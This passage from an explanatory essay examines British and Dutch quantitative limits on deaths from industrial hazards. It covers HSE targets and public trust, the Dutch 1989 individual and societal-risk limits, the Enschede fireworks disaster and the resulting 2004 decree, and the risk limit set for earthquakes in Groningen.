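The suggested target for a single worker's risk from one accident at an existing site was 1 in 100,000 a year. The most common errors came from confusing this kind of target with the others. Some companies divided the individual limit by the number of people exposed, although one person's risk does not depend on how many others share it.

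Others compared the frequency of an accident with a target meant for an individual's risk. Suppose the target is 1 in 100,000 a year, and an accident kills one of six shift operators once in 10,000 years. Each operator's risk is 1 in 60,000 a year, less than twice the target. An engineer who compares the accident's frequency with the target will conclude that the accident is ten times too frequent and may buy an expensive shutdown system that the plant does not need.

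The opposite mistake, looking only at each individual's risk, is more dangerous. If an accident with the same frequency kills ten out of sixty workers, each worker's risk is again 1 in 60,000, and a company making this mistake will see almost nothing wrong. But the target for an accident with ten deaths is 1 in 100,000, so this one is ten times too frequent.

Stanley and colleagues had seen similar sites use targets that differed by a factor of ten or more for no clear reason, and had seen several errors in one assessment cancel each other out. They drew on their own consulting experience, not a survey, so their evidence cannot show how common the mistakes are. But they cite a 2009 review by HSE and its laboratory, which also found that companies generally justified their targets poorly.

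HSE has since withdrawn the guidance that contained the limit line, but the framework remains in use. The inspectors' guidance on the multiplier, which HSE updated in April 2023, still follows the 2001 document.

### Whether the public trusted HSE

Few people could check these calculations, so the framework depended on trust in HSE. HSE's *Perceptions of and trust in the Health and Safety Executive* describes how researchers began with open-ended discussions among members of the public and then tested the results in a larger survey. According to EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003), the research found that people trusted HSE more than most comparable bodies because they saw it as independent of vested interests and concerned for the public.

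They also knew little about what HSE did. Many had heard of its inspections and investigations, but EHS Today reports that very few knew of its policy work, which includes the tolerability limits. Their trust was therefore a judgement about HSE's motives and cannot count as approval of 1 in 10,000 or any other figure.

The 30 focus groups in the same research gave a more complicated picture. *Critical trust* (Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2004) argued that people cannot be sorted into those who trust a regulator and those who do not. Many participants relied on HSE while criticising it as petty, short of money or too slow to act before an accident. They also viewed the Railways Inspectorate quite differently, although it was institutionally linked to HSE. Trust in a regulator may thus depend on the industry it oversees, which is a problem for a framework meant to cover every industry.

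HSE paid for this research, though the researchers published their conclusions as their own. They found goodwill, but by 2010 and 2011 two government-backed reviews were describing widespread public antipathy towards health and safety regulation in general.

HSE's later study, *Provision of public assurance that major hazards are properly controlled*, examined what would reassure people about major hazards in particular. Researchers held 12 focus groups in six places between December 2004 and February 2005. Each group met twice, and HSE staff from four industries attended the second meeting. Participants scored the parts of a regulatory system that had come up in their first discussions. They rated outside checks on a company's safety systems, expert inspectors, and named safety staff at the plant as most important. They also wanted frequent inspections, some of them unannounced, and penalties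 for companies that did not meet the standards.

HSE (2005) reported that the participants concluded HSE was doing a crucial job well, although they reached this view after its own staff had explained the system to them. HSE's summary of what the participants wanted does not include a maximum yearly risk of death.

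## The Dutch limits of 1989: one in a million and the societal-risk line

Dutch ministers sent their risk limits to Parliament, whereas in Britain HSE chose the limits and left Parliament to decide whether an industry's benefits were worth the risk. *Premises for Risk Management*, an annex to the Dutch national environmental plan of 1989, set the maximum permitted individual risk from a hazardous plant at 1 in a million a year. It also set a limit on societal risk, drawn as an FN line, under which accidents with N or more deaths may happen at most 0.001/N² times a year.

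### Factories and gas in a crowded country

The Netherlands had little spare land to put between factories and houses. Ale, who helped develop Dutch risk policy, describes the worst case in the history *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023). The Rijnmond, a strip of harbour and industry between Rotterdam and the sea, had about two million inhabitants and a third of Europe's refining capacity. In 1968 an explosion at a Shell works there killed two people and damaged thousands of houses. A Shell director told residents that they could accept the risk or be unemployed.

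A run of explosions in the 1970s made the danger a national issue. In 1974 an explosion killed 28 people at a plant in Flixborough, England, that was partly owned by the Dutch company DSM. DSM insisted that such an accident was impossible in the Netherlands, but in 1975 a similar explosion at its own works in Beek killed 14. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed 216.

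Meanwhile the country was bringing in more flammable gas. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government wanted other sources of energy, including liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Algeria. Oil companies were also promoting liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) as a cheap motor fuel, which brought it to filling stations in residential streets. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* recounts how a 1975 proposal to let LNG tankers into Rotterdam led to predictions of gas clouds exploding with the force of an atomic bomb. Both sides of the argument needed to know how likely such an explosion was.

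The first rules for LPG stations limited building by distance from the tank, without using probability. In 1978 the chief inspector for the environment banned buildings within 25 metres, and allowed two houses between 25 and 50 metres away, eight between 50 and 100, and fifteen between 100 and 150. He set no restriction beyond 150 metres. Such a table is easy to apply, but it gives no way to tell whether a station that meets it is safe enough, or to compare a station with a refinery. A rule strict enough to keep everybody out of reach of the worst possible accident would have needed more land than the country had.

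### What the dikes had taught

Dutch engineers traditionally raised a dike to slightly above the level of the last flood. In the 1930s two civil servants, Van Veen and Wemelsfelder, analysed records of high tides and showed that raising a dike makes flooding less likely but never impossible. The government did not act on warnings based on this work, and in 1953 the sea broke through the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,835 people.

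The Delta Committee, which planned the new defences, then adopted the statistical method. One of its members, the mathematician Van Dantzig, looked for the dike height that minimised the cost of construction plus the expected cost of future floods. For the most important stretch of coast, this work led to a standard that the sea should rise above the design level no more than once in 10,000 years.

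In 1972 Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, applied the figure to industry. If a flood comes once in 10,000 years and kills one inhabitant in a thousand, each person's risk of dying in one is 1 in 10 million a year, which he considered negligible.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, a dike can fail before the water reaches the top, so the chance of a flood is not the same as the chance of a very high tide. Second, the committee had chosen its standard by comparing costs, so it would have chosen a stricter one if dikes had been cheaper to build. Buschmann's method would then have given a lower negligible risk for chemical plants too, even though the plants and their neighbours were the same. The precedent was more useful in getting the Dutch used to the idea that the state could decide openly on a small probability of disaster.

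### From filling stations to a national limit

The regional authority for the Rijnmond set up a committee on the safety of local residents, known as COVO, to find out whether analysts could calculate such probabilities for industry. Following the example of Canvey Island, it commissioned a study of six installations. The study showed that the calculations were feasible but slow and expensive, so the environment ministry paid for software to do them. The chemical companies that had taken part in the study refused to contribute, saying they would not help to build weapons for the "enemy".

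In 1983 the research organisation TNO finished a similar study of the whole LPG trade, from the ports to the filling stations. It calculated the expected number of deaths, the risk to a person at a given place, and the chance that a single accident would kill a given number of people. It did not judge whether these risks were acceptable, because it had not studied the economic and environmental questions that politicians also had to consider.

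A government committee on LPG, set up in 1980, had by then found that if it always had to choose the safest option, and doing nothing was an option, it would have to do nothing every time. It could avoid this only by accepting that some "residual risk" might remain if the benefits were large enough. A test case came in 1981, when an American company in Bergen op Zoom could stay in business only if the authorities accepted such a risk. The authorities and the company reached an agreement based on a calculation like those for the Rijnmond.

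The committee's chairman, Gruijters, then asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point. Ale traces the limits to this question. The committee decided that the search could stop if the government had a general standard for risk, independent of LPG, much as it already had standards for pollution. The limits for individual and societal risk appeared in a memorandum on LPG that the environment minister presented to the lower house of Parliament on 2 February 1984, also on behalf of the ministers for economic affairs and transport.

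About 800 filling stations turned out to exceed the limits, which had been derived without regard to cost. The government had planned to adapt, move or close all of these stations, but it ran out of money after 204. The rest waited until after the Enschede fireworks disaster of 2000.

*Premises for Risk Management* extended the approach to other hazards. The government attached a preliminary version to its environmental programme for 1986–1990 and the full version to the national plan. Outside the chemical industry, hardly anyone knew how large the risks were. The government therefore set the figures first and put off binding rules until it understood how they would affect planning and permits. The individual limit became legally binding only in 2004.

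*Not all risks are equal* (Health Council of the Netherlands, 1995) and *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008) both date the full version to 1989. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues) gives the year as 1999, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because Jongejan's thesis has nearly the same sentence with 1989.

### Who agreed to the figures

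By 1989 the government had brought its approach to Parliament three times, in the LPG memorandum, the preliminary version and the annex. Each time, ministers answerable to Parliament took responsibility for it. They had to settle their differences first, since the transport ministry had for years resisted the environment ministry's attempts to control the LPG trade. This is much better evidence of political endorsement than the British had for Canvey, where MPs debated one island's safety and a committee later turned the island's risk into a standard.

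It is weaker evidence that MPs endorsed the particular figures. The annex was part of a plan for all environmental policy, and an MP could support that plan without having a view on whether the limit should be 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. The binding rules were also still to come, so nobody could tell MPs which houses a town would be unable to build or which plants would have to move.

Before setting the limits, the government consulted mainly experts and official advisers. In 1980 it asked the Provisional Central Council for Environmental Protection about the legislation and the Health Council about the acceptability of risks and how to set standards. The Provisional Central Council rejected a draft law on the transport of dangerous goods because it wanted a broader law that would limit the probability of an accident as well as the damage. From January 1985, organisations working on industrial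 safety also met in a series of workshops, which TNO (1987) documented.

The Health Council of the Netherlands published a commentary on the annex six years later. The council thought that risks with the same probability of death may still differ in ways that matter. *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) followed with the council's proposals for developing the policy. Psychologists in the Netherlands had been making a similar point since the 1970s. They found that people's judgement of a hazard depends on features such as choice, control and the number of people it could kill at once. The Dutch limits reflect only the number of people killed at once.

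Residents had less say in the 1989 limits than they had once had in decisions about single factories. After a barge of gunpowder blew up in Leiden in 1807 and killed 151 people, a decree by Napoleon required the authorities to inform residents before licensing a dangerous business and to let them object. A royal decree of 1814 also required officials to record the objections and what they had done about them. By the 1980s, these disputes often ended in court. Ale writes that one of the government's aims in 1989 was to agree on a common approach in Parliament so that most of the arguments between neighbours and applicants would stop.

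There is a good case for a national limit, because it protects people equally whether or not they can afford a lawyer. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes equal protection for everyone as the policy's original principle. But residents who lose the chance to argue about a plant near them have more reason to expect a say in setting the limit. They seem to have had little say in it beyond electing the MPs who received the annex.

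### One per cent of the lowest death rate

The usual derivation of the individual limit starts from the age group least likely to die. In late childhood, the yearly risk of death is about 1 in 10,000. An industrial hazard should add no more than 1 per cent to that risk, which gives a limit of 1 in a million per year. Jongejan also puts 1 in a million at roughly 1 per cent of the death rate in the strongest age group.

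This argument avoids the main objection to the British limits because it does not rely on the risks that miners or motorists put up with. The limit also protects everyone else at least as well as it protects the children, since the same added risk is a smaller share of the danger that anyone older or weaker already faces. HSE used a similar argument for the same figure, but treated it as the level below which a risk is broadly acceptable.

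The weak step in the derivation is the choice of 1 per cent, because an increase of 3 per cent in a child's risk of dying would also be hard to notice and would make the limit three times looser. Like the British limits, the derivation also counts only one hazard at a time, so a child within reach of ten plants, each exactly at the limit, would have a 10 per cent higher risk of dying that year. Diseases and natural accidents, unlike the risk from a plant, are not imposed by one person on another for profit, so even a small added risk from a plant may need a justification, whether or not anyone would notice it.

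The Dutch may not have arrived at the figure this way. Jongejan cites research by Kelly and Cardon, who traced 1 in a million to two American scientists looking for a measure of negligible cancer risk. The scientists had proposed a stricter value, but the US Environmental Protection Agency chose 1 in a million, and the figure spread to other American rules and then around the world. Others quoted in *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* explained the figure as the approximate risk from natural hazards such as floods and lightning, or thought it largely symbolic.

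If the Dutch borrowed the number from American rules on cancer, they may have changed its meaning. In 1984 Zielhuis, a Dutch specialist in occupational health, cited an American committee that treated a risk of 1 in a million over a lifetime as close to zero. Spread over 70 years, that is 1 in 70 million a year. The Dutch limit of 1 in a million a year is seventy times as high.

Earlier Dutch proposals also show how much the result depends on the starting point.

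| Proposal | Reasoning | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Buschmann, 1972 | A flood once in 10,000 years that kills one inhabitant in a thousand | 1 in 10 million |
| Van Trier, 1975 | A thousandth of the 1 in a million that he thought people accept by choice | 1 in a billion |
| Usual derivation of the 1989 limit | 1 per cent of the lowest death rate at any age | 1 in a million |

Van Trier and Buschmann both compared their figures with the risk of dying in a natural disaster, but they also disagreed about how large that risk was. Van Trier put it at 1 in a billion a year, while Buschmann, using American data, put it at 1 in a million.

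Officials may well have come up with the 1989 derivation to justify a number already in use. That would explain why it leads so neatly to a power of ten, though it would not make the reasoning bad. The derivation also did not settle who should have this protection. When a Dutch advisory board discussed cancer-causing substances in the workplace in 1992, the employees' delegates wanted the same limit for workers as for the public, 1 in a million. The employers' delegates wanted 1 in 10,000, the risk of a fatal accident in a safe industry. The board proposed 1 in a million as a target and 1 in 10,000 as the maximum.

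It is also unclear whether anyone can measure so small a risk. Teams of analysts assessing the same plant have obtained results that differ by a factor of ten or more, so one consultant could place a house inside the 1 in a million contour and another could place it well outside. The authorities responded by prescribing a single model that leaves analysts little room for judgement, as Jonkman and colleagues describe. Identical plants now get the same result, but it may still be wrong by a factor of ten, and analysts have less opportunity to correct it using what they know about the site.

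### A line drawn for filling stations

For societal risk, the Dutch line gives these maximum frequencies:

| Deaths (N) | Highest permitted frequency of N or more deaths | Deaths a year if every such accident killed exactly N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million a year | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion a year | 0.000001 |

The last column shows that, because of the squared term, the line allows fewer deaths on average from large accidents than from small ones.

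The starting point, 0.001, came from the LPG stations. Jongejan writes that the government first developed the line for them and later applied it to every site covered by the Seveso Directive, the European directive on major accidents. So a filling station with one tank and a chemical complex with dozens are held to the same line.

This favours hazards that come in many small units. If 800 filling stations each sat exactly on the line, one of them would have an accident with ten or more deaths about once in 125 years. A single complex that supplied as much fuel would have to limit such accidents to one in 100,000 years. Jongejan objects to the uniform line for a different reason. He agrees that everybody should have the same limit on individual risk, because that limit is about equity, but he regards societal risk as a question of efficiency and thinks the line should differ where preventing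 accidents costs much more or much less than usual.

The government justified treating large accidents more strictly on the usual ground that the public gives much more weight to the size of a disaster than to its probability. In support, Jonkman and colleagues cite psychological research that found that the potential for catastrophe strongly affects how people perceive a risk.

This supports some extra strictness, but not a particular amount. A power of 1.5 would also express aversion to disasters, but at 1,000 deaths it would allow a frequency about thirty times higher than the square does. It is also debatable whether fear of disasters should count at all. A stricter line makes sense when a disaster does harm beyond the deaths, such as by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community. But if people simply notice one large accident more than a hundred small ones, a stricter line may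 lead the government to spend money preventing deaths that make the news when it could have prevented more deaths elsewhere.

The Dutch government did not apply this aversion to flooding, the country's greatest danger. Jongejan points out that the cost-benefit studies for the flood defences counted a thousand deaths as exactly a thousand times as bad as one. Jonkman and colleagues later estimated how high a squared line would have to be for each area protected by a ring of dikes to meet it. The constant that sets the line's height is 0.001 for chemical plants. For the eight areas with the highest societal risk, it would have to be between 27 and 150, at least 27,000 times higher. A ring of dikes protects far more people than live near a factory, and the state cannot remove the threat of the sea by refusing a licence, as it can with a factory. These differences justify a looser line for floods,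 but it is hard to believe that people are so much less averse to mass deaths from floods than from explosions.

### When the safer plant fails

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected to limit lines of any slope because the result depends only on the worst point of a plant's curve. A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at a single point, however low the curve is everywhere else.

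Two invented plants show what can go wrong under the Dutch societal-risk line. One is a depot with only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 2 in 10 million a year. The other is a works with three possible accidents.

| | Depot | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of accidents with 1 death | none | 9 in 10,000 |
| Frequency of accidents with 10 deaths | none | 9 in a million |
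| Frequency of accidents with 100 deaths | 2 in 10 million | 9 in 100 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Result under the Dutch line | fails | passes |

The depot fails because its accident is twice as frequent as the line allows for 100 deaths. The works passes because it stays just below the line at every point, although it would kill about fifty times as many people on average. Aversion to large accidents does not explain this result, because the works is still worse when each accident is weighted by the square of its deaths, so that one with 100 deaths counts ten thousand times as much as one with a single death. With this weighting, the depot scores 0.002 a year and the works 0.0027.

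A societal-risk line can also change which of two options is allowed, depending on what is already on the site. Suppose a company wants to add a unit. Unit A could have an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 8 in a million a year, and unit B one that kills 100, with a frequency of 8 in 100 million a year. On an empty site, either unit would pass. If the site already has a possible accident that would kill 100 people, with a frequency of 5 in 100 million a year, A passes and B fails. If the existing accident would instead kill 10 people, with a frequency of 5 in a million a year, B passes and A fails. Each unit adds the same risk in both cases, yet the existing risk determines which one is permitted, even though that risk remains whichever unit the company builds.

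Evans and Verlander recommended that regulators rate how bad each possible death toll would be, multiply each rating by the probability of an accident with that toll, and add up the results. This method uses the whole curve, and it would always rank units A and B in the same order.

The Dutch can answer part of the objection, because they apply the individual limit as well as the line, and in many places the works would fail that limit. Its 0.001 expected deaths a year would have to be spread over at least about a thousand people to keep each person's risk at or below 1 in a million. Somebody in a small village would therefore be over the limit, but in a town the works could still pass both tests.

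A second reply is that the line need not decide the matter. According to the Ministerie van VROM's *Eindrapportage Evaluatie Groepsrisico* (2010), the government chose to make local authorities account for societal risk instead of setting a hard legal norm. An authority may allow a risk above the line if it publicly gives its reasons, and it must also account for risks below the line. It could therefore approve the depot by explaining that the depot's total risk is low, but would still have to justify the risk from the works.

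The alternative, a weighted total, would require someone to put a number on how much worse a hundred deaths in one accident are than a hundred deaths in separate accidents, and the public would find it harder to check than a curve and a line. A regulator might also want a ceiling on the largest accidents, whatever the average, because the estimates for them are so uncertain. The line is useful as a warning that a plant needs a closer look, but the objection is strong when an authority uses the line to decide which of two plants may go ahead.

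### The negligible levels

The 1989 annex also set a lower level for each kind of risk, at a hundredth of the maximum, below which the government regarded the risk as negligible. For individual risk, this level was 1 in 100 million a year. *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997) reports that risks between the two levels had to be reduced to the negligible level within one generation.

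The limits began with Gruijters's question about where the search for safer alternatives could stop. The answer in 1984 was a limit, and in 1989 the stopping point was a hundred times lower.

The government later dropped the negligible levels for industrial hazards but kept the maximum, along with a duty to make risks as low as reasonably achievable, similar to the British ALARP. The lower levels were never very practical. By the standard derivation, 1 in 100 million adds a hundredth of 1 per cent to a child's risk of dying in a year, so cutting a plant's risk from the maximum to that level could cost a great deal and save almost nobody. Analysts could disagree by a factor of ten about a risk of 1 in a million, so they had little hope of confirming one a hundred times smaller. The government also could not yet afford to bring hundreds of filling stations below even the maximum.

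A duty that already weighs cost against risk also makes a fixed lower level less necessary. Jongejan warns that people often think the duty requires continuous risk reduction, when it can sometimes be reasonable to let a risk rise, for example if safety measures become more expensive. The maximum individual risk has lasted much better than the negligible level. The government still described 1 in a million as the basic level of protection in answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in the 2018–2019 session.

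## Enschede and Groningen: the Dutch limits after disaster and distrust

Until 2004 the Dutch limits were government policy, and it was unclear how far anyone had to obey them. A fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000 led the government to make the limit on individual risk binding. In Groningen, where gas extraction was causing earthquakes, the government adopted a new limit in 2015 that was ten times looser than the one for factories. By then many residents had stopped believing what officials told them about safety.

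### A fireworks depot in a residential district

On 13 May 2000 the SE Fireworks depot blew up in Roombeek, a residential part of Enschede. The explosion killed 22 people, four of them firefighters, and injured about 950. The city, the province and the national government appointed an independent commission, the Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp, which interviewed 243 people and published its findings nine months later in *De vuurwerkramp* (2001). One of its four stated aims was to help restore trust in government.

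The commission held the company responsible for storing more fireworks, and heavier kinds, than its permits allowed. It also found serious failings at every level of government. The company had put up storage containers and prefabricated boxes without the proper permits, and the city had adjusted the paperwork afterwards instead of making the company remove them. Inspectors had seldom checked what was stored there. After a fireworks factory exploded at Culemborg in 1991, investigators had warned that fireworks officially classed as fairly harmless could explode all at once when stored in bulk. National ministries had received this warning but did little about it.

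A stricter risk limit would probably not have prevented the disaster. Analysts normally calculate a site's risk by assuming that it contains what its permit allows. If the permit allows only fireworks that burn rather than explode, the calculation will show little danger to people a few streets away, and the site will pass almost any limit. In Enschede, the depot's contents did not match its permit and the official classification of the fireworks was wrong, so a calculation would have greatly understated the danger from the Roombeek depot.

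People still doubted the official account more than twenty years after the explosion. In June 2021 an MP's motion called for another independent inquiry that would consider the researcher Van Buitenen's findings on the rules for storing, classifying and extinguishing fireworks. Universiteit Twente's *Onderzoek Vuurwerkramp Enschede* (2022) describes how a team from two universities took on the work.

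### The individual limit becomes law

In 1993 the environment minister told Parliament that he would put the risk limits into law as soon as possible. Officials then spent years disagreeing about which level of government should set the limits and how strictly land-use plans should follow them. The Enschede explosion sped up the legislation, and in May 2004 the government issued the External Safety Decree (Staatsblad, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen*, 2004).

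Its explanatory note describes two problems with the old arrangement. Courts used the limits as a starting point, but nobody was certain they were binding. The rules also required a new LPG station to keep its distance from houses, but let a council approve new houses right next to an existing station.

The decree closed this gap by setting rules for both the authorities that license plants and those that approve building plans. Neither may allow a "vulnerable" building, such as a home, school, hospital or large office, to be exposed to an individual risk above 1 in a million a year. For small offices, most shops, sports halls and scattered houses, the same figure is only a target that the authorities must meet as far as possible. Playgrounds are also in this weaker category, although its drafters wanted special protection for children.

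Existing sites had more time. Authorities had three years to bring the risk to vulnerable buildings below 1 in 100,000 a year, and until 2010 to bring it below 1 in a million. Existing buildings in the weaker category had no deadline, because the government thought the cost of clearing or protecting them would be disproportionate. The minister could also exempt an area from the stricter level for a weighty public interest, provided nobody's risk exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year.

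So even the binding limit depended partly on cost and on who was there first. A larger gap was that the limit applied to each site separately, as in Britain, because the government expected a combined limit to be too hard to administer. The government assumed that the combined risk from neighbouring sites would stay below 1 in 100,000, the limit for existing situations, and reported that it did in practice. A house could therefore be exposed to up to ten times the basic limit without any site breaking the law.

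The other gap was in land-use plans. A council had to apply the limit when it adopted or changed a plan, but in 85 per cent of the municipalities researchers had examined, about half the plans were out of date. If an old plan allowed houses near a dangerous site and a building application met the other requirements, the council could not refuse the permit. The government promised to change the law.

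The decree also does not apply to fireworks depots. A separate Fireworks Decree sets safety distances for them based on the effects of an explosion, regardless of its probability. The government took the same approach to other materials that can explode all at once, except at the large sites covered by the European rules on major accidents. This is a sensible response to Enschede, because a fixed distance still protects people when the estimated probability is badly wrong, although it too depends on inspectors checking what is in the depot. But Enschede thus led to a binding probability limit that does not cover fireworks depots, the hazard that caused the disaster.

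### What the account of societal risk must contain

For societal risk, the government kept the 1989 line as an "orientation value", which an authority may exceed if it publicly gives its reasons. According to the explanatory note, a binding norm would be difficult to apply in land-use plans, whether as a frequency or as a maximum number of people per hectare. The cabinet was to decide by 2005 whether to put societal risk into law in some other way. It eventually chose to keep the duty to give an account.

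Suppose a council wants to allow 400 homes near a chemical plant (the figures are invented). Under the decree, the explanation of its decision has to cover these points:

1. How many people are in the area that an accident could affect, and how many there will be once the homes are built.
2. The societal risk now, and how much the new homes add. The council compares it with the orientation value at three points, which are 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. If the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths would rise from 5 in 100 million to 3 in 10 million a year, the plan takes the risk from half the orientation value to three times that value.
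3. What the plant's operator is doing to reduce the risk, what its permit requires, and what the plan itself could do, such as keeping the tallest blocks away from the plant.
4. The advantages and disadvantages of other plans with a lower societal risk, for instance building fewer homes or building them elsewhere.
5. Further measures that are possible or planned for the near future.
6. How well the emergency services could fight an accident and limit its effects.
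7. Whether people in the area could get themselves to safety.

Before deciding, the council must consult the authority that licenses the plant and give the regional fire service a chance to advise. An authority licensing a plant must write a shorter account, which does not discuss alternative sites, and consult the municipalities that an accident could reach.

The council can then approve the homes. The decree does not specify how much housing would justify a risk three times the orientation value, or whether ten times would be too much. The last two points were new, and they correct a weakness of the FN curve, which can be identical for a nursing home and for offices whose staff can run.

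The official calculation for the curve also left out the plant's own workers and people passing on the road, and it counted only deaths within about two or three weeks. The explanatory note warned that the result could therefore underestimate the number of victims, and that authorities should allow for this.

The decree gives no special part in the account to people who would live in the new homes or already live nearby. They have the ordinary rights to comment on and object to a plan, but the decree requires advice only from officials. The council must explain why it finds a risk acceptable, but it does not have to find out whether the residents agree.

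### How councils carried it out

A 2010 evaluation published by the environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM) examined this duty through case files, interviews, a small survey and meetings with experts. In most decisions, the researchers found no sign that anyone had consciously weighed the risk. Many documents did not state how many people were in the area or whether they were especially vulnerable. Councils gave little or no attention to alternative locations or to reducing the danger at its source. Some ignored the fire service's advice without saying why, and precautions discussed in a plan's explanation were often missing from its binding rules.

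Elected administrators were seldom involved. The officials who were involved often did not know enough to tell whether a consultant's risk calculation was correct. They also could not easily have someone repeat it, because the documents did not list the information it was based on.

The researchers gave three explanations. Nobody had made clear what the duty was for, so planners and firefighters expected different things from it. Societal risk also seemed less urgent than subjects on which the law gives a clear yes or no, such as building on polluted soil. Finally, it was considered too late, after the council had chosen the location and mostly wanted confirmation that the project could proceed. According to the evaluation, one common attitude was to accept that a place is unsafe but go ahead anyway because the railway happens to run through the city centre.

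The second explanation counts against the government's 2004 decision not to set a binding norm. That decision left room for local judgement, but it also gave busy councils a reason to spend their time on something else. A binding norm would have got more attention, though it would also have had the faults of any limit line, including the possibility of rejecting the safer of two plants.

The researchers concluded that the duty had not lowered societal risk locally and that the risk seemed to have grown. They could not quantify the increase, because nobody kept a national record of societal risk and the calculation methods had changed over the years. The risk might have grown faster without the duty. They had also studied only cases in which a council wrote an account, so they would have missed any project that a council dropped early because it looked too dangerous. Several national programmes,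 including safety measures at LPG stations and a new freight railway, had probably reduced the risk in some places.

Most people in the field still wanted to keep the decision local. The researchers suggested improving the system by publishing the level of societal risk every year and giving one body in each layer of government responsibility for it. They also suggested helping residents take part in safety policy, 21 years after the government had set the line.

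Some municipalities later standardised their accounts of societal risk. One *Standaard Verantwoording Groepsrisico* ("standard account of societal risk", 2017) uses the same text for factories, pipelines and roads, and discusses a particular source of danger only where there is a reason to. Another document with the same title has a flow chart and a zone map to help officials write the safety paragraph of a plan. A standard text saves work where a plan hardly changes the risk, such as an extension to one house. But a text written before a project is proposed cannot show that the council weighed that project's benefits against its dangers.

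### Why there is only one way to calculate

The decree also stopped authorities and companies from choosing their own method. Decisions about complex sites must use a calculation that follows the minister's instructions, and authorities may not use company data more than five years old. For more than 90 per cent of sites, officials do not need to calculate individual risk because they can read the required distance from a table.

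Because analysts disagreed, as Jonkman and colleagues describe, the government could hardly have left the choice of method open once the limit was binding. Otherwise, a company and nearby residents could each have hired a consultant whose risk contour put the nearest house on the side that suited them.

However, the 2010 evaluation found that analysts could include safety measures in the calculation only to a very limited extent. If a company installed better equipment that the model did not include, its calculated risk would stay the same, so it would have less reason to spend the money.

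A prescribed method can also change. If a vulnerable building is found to exceed a limit under new rules, the decree gives authorities three years to act where the risk is above 1 in 100,000 and five years where it is above 1 in a million. A family could therefore learn that its home no longer met the standard even though nothing at the plant had changed. This is a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but it shows that "1 in a million" in the law refers to the risk as calculated by the current official method.

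### From a line on a graph to areas on a map

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, merged the decree into a general system of law on land use and the environment. The individual risk limit for homes and other vulnerable buildings is still 1 in a million a year. A new category of "very vulnerable" buildings covers places such as schools, hospitals and nursing homes, where people need help to escape.

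The bigger change concerns societal risk. The law now marks "attention areas" around dangerous sites and routes, where people indoors may not be adequately protected against an accident without extra measures. There are separate areas for fire, explosion and toxic gas. A council that wants to build in one must consider the chance that an accident will kill ten or more people. It can do so by keeping certain buildings out, moving them further away, or requiring stronger construction. It no longer has to calculate an FN curve and compare it with the orientation value, though it still may.

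This addresses some of the complaints made in 2010. A planner can see an attention area on a map before choosing a location, and a resident can understand it without knowing about logarithmic scales. But an attention area shows where an accident could do harm and gives little indication of how likely one is. Two councils could make very different choices about the same danger, and without the old line it is harder to show that one of them has accepted too much risk.

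### A limit for earthquakes

The Groningen field, one of the largest gas fields in the world, has supplied the Netherlands since the 1960s. Its operator was NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, and the state received most of the profits. As the gas came out, the sandstone holding it compacted and old faults began to slip. The strongest earthquake, at Huizinge in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. That is small by the standards of Italy or Japan, but Groningen's earthquakes are shallow and its brick houses were not built to withstand them.

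In January 2013 the regulator, State Supervision of Mines, advised cutting production as quickly and as far as realistically possible. The minister of economic affairs ordered more research first. Production in 2013 rose to about 54 billion cubic metres, more than in the year of the Huizinge earthquake.

There was no limit for this kind of risk at the time. An advisory committee under Henry Meijdam proposed one in 2015, and the government adopted it. Under this limit, the yearly probability that an earthquake kills someone by damaging a building they are in or near should be no more than 1 in 100,000. Houses with a risk between that level and 1 in 10,000 could stay in use for some years while they waited for strengthening, and any house above 1 in 10,000 needed immediate attention. The limit for chemical plants applies to a place on the map, but this one applies to a building, because two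 neighbouring houses can be shaken equally hard and only one collapse.

The committee argued that people in Groningen were entitled to the same basic safety as everyone else in the country. It found comparable standards in the building rules, which aim at a similar level of protection against collapse, and in the new flood defence policy, under which nobody behind a dike should have a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000.

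Equal protection is an attractive principle, but what it requires depends on whom Groningen's residents are compared with. The limit for people living near a chemical plant was 1 in a million, ten times stricter than Groningen's. The earthquakes were more like chemical plant accidents than floods, because a company was causing them through its business and the state could order it to produce less. The comparison with dikes has the same weakness as HSE's use of the Thames Barrier, because both involve protection from the sea, which is a natural danger.

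The looser limit had a practical justification. The houses, like the plants at Canvey, already existed, and a limit of 1 in a million would have added many more of them to the list for strengthening, when builders could not keep up with those already on it. This is a good reason for a transitional limit, which the committee had included, but a weaker one for setting the final limit at 1 in 100,000.

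### What the limit did for residents

Residents had several reasons to distrust the figure. For years the calculations came from NAM, the company that would have to sell less gas if the risk turned out to be too high. NAM had also long decided claims for damage its own activities had caused. The limit counted only deaths, so a house could meet it while its owners suffered other harm. Nobody has died in a collapsing house in Groningen, but tens of thousands of households have had damage, and many have gone through years of inspections and disputes. Researchers at the University of Groningen found that people whose homes had been damaged more than once felt less safe, trusted the government less and reported poorer health.

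The limit affected people mainly through the programme to strengthen houses. A computer model estimated the risk to each type of building, and inspectors and engineers had to work out what each house needed. The work went slowly, partly because the authorities kept changing the procedure and the technical standards.

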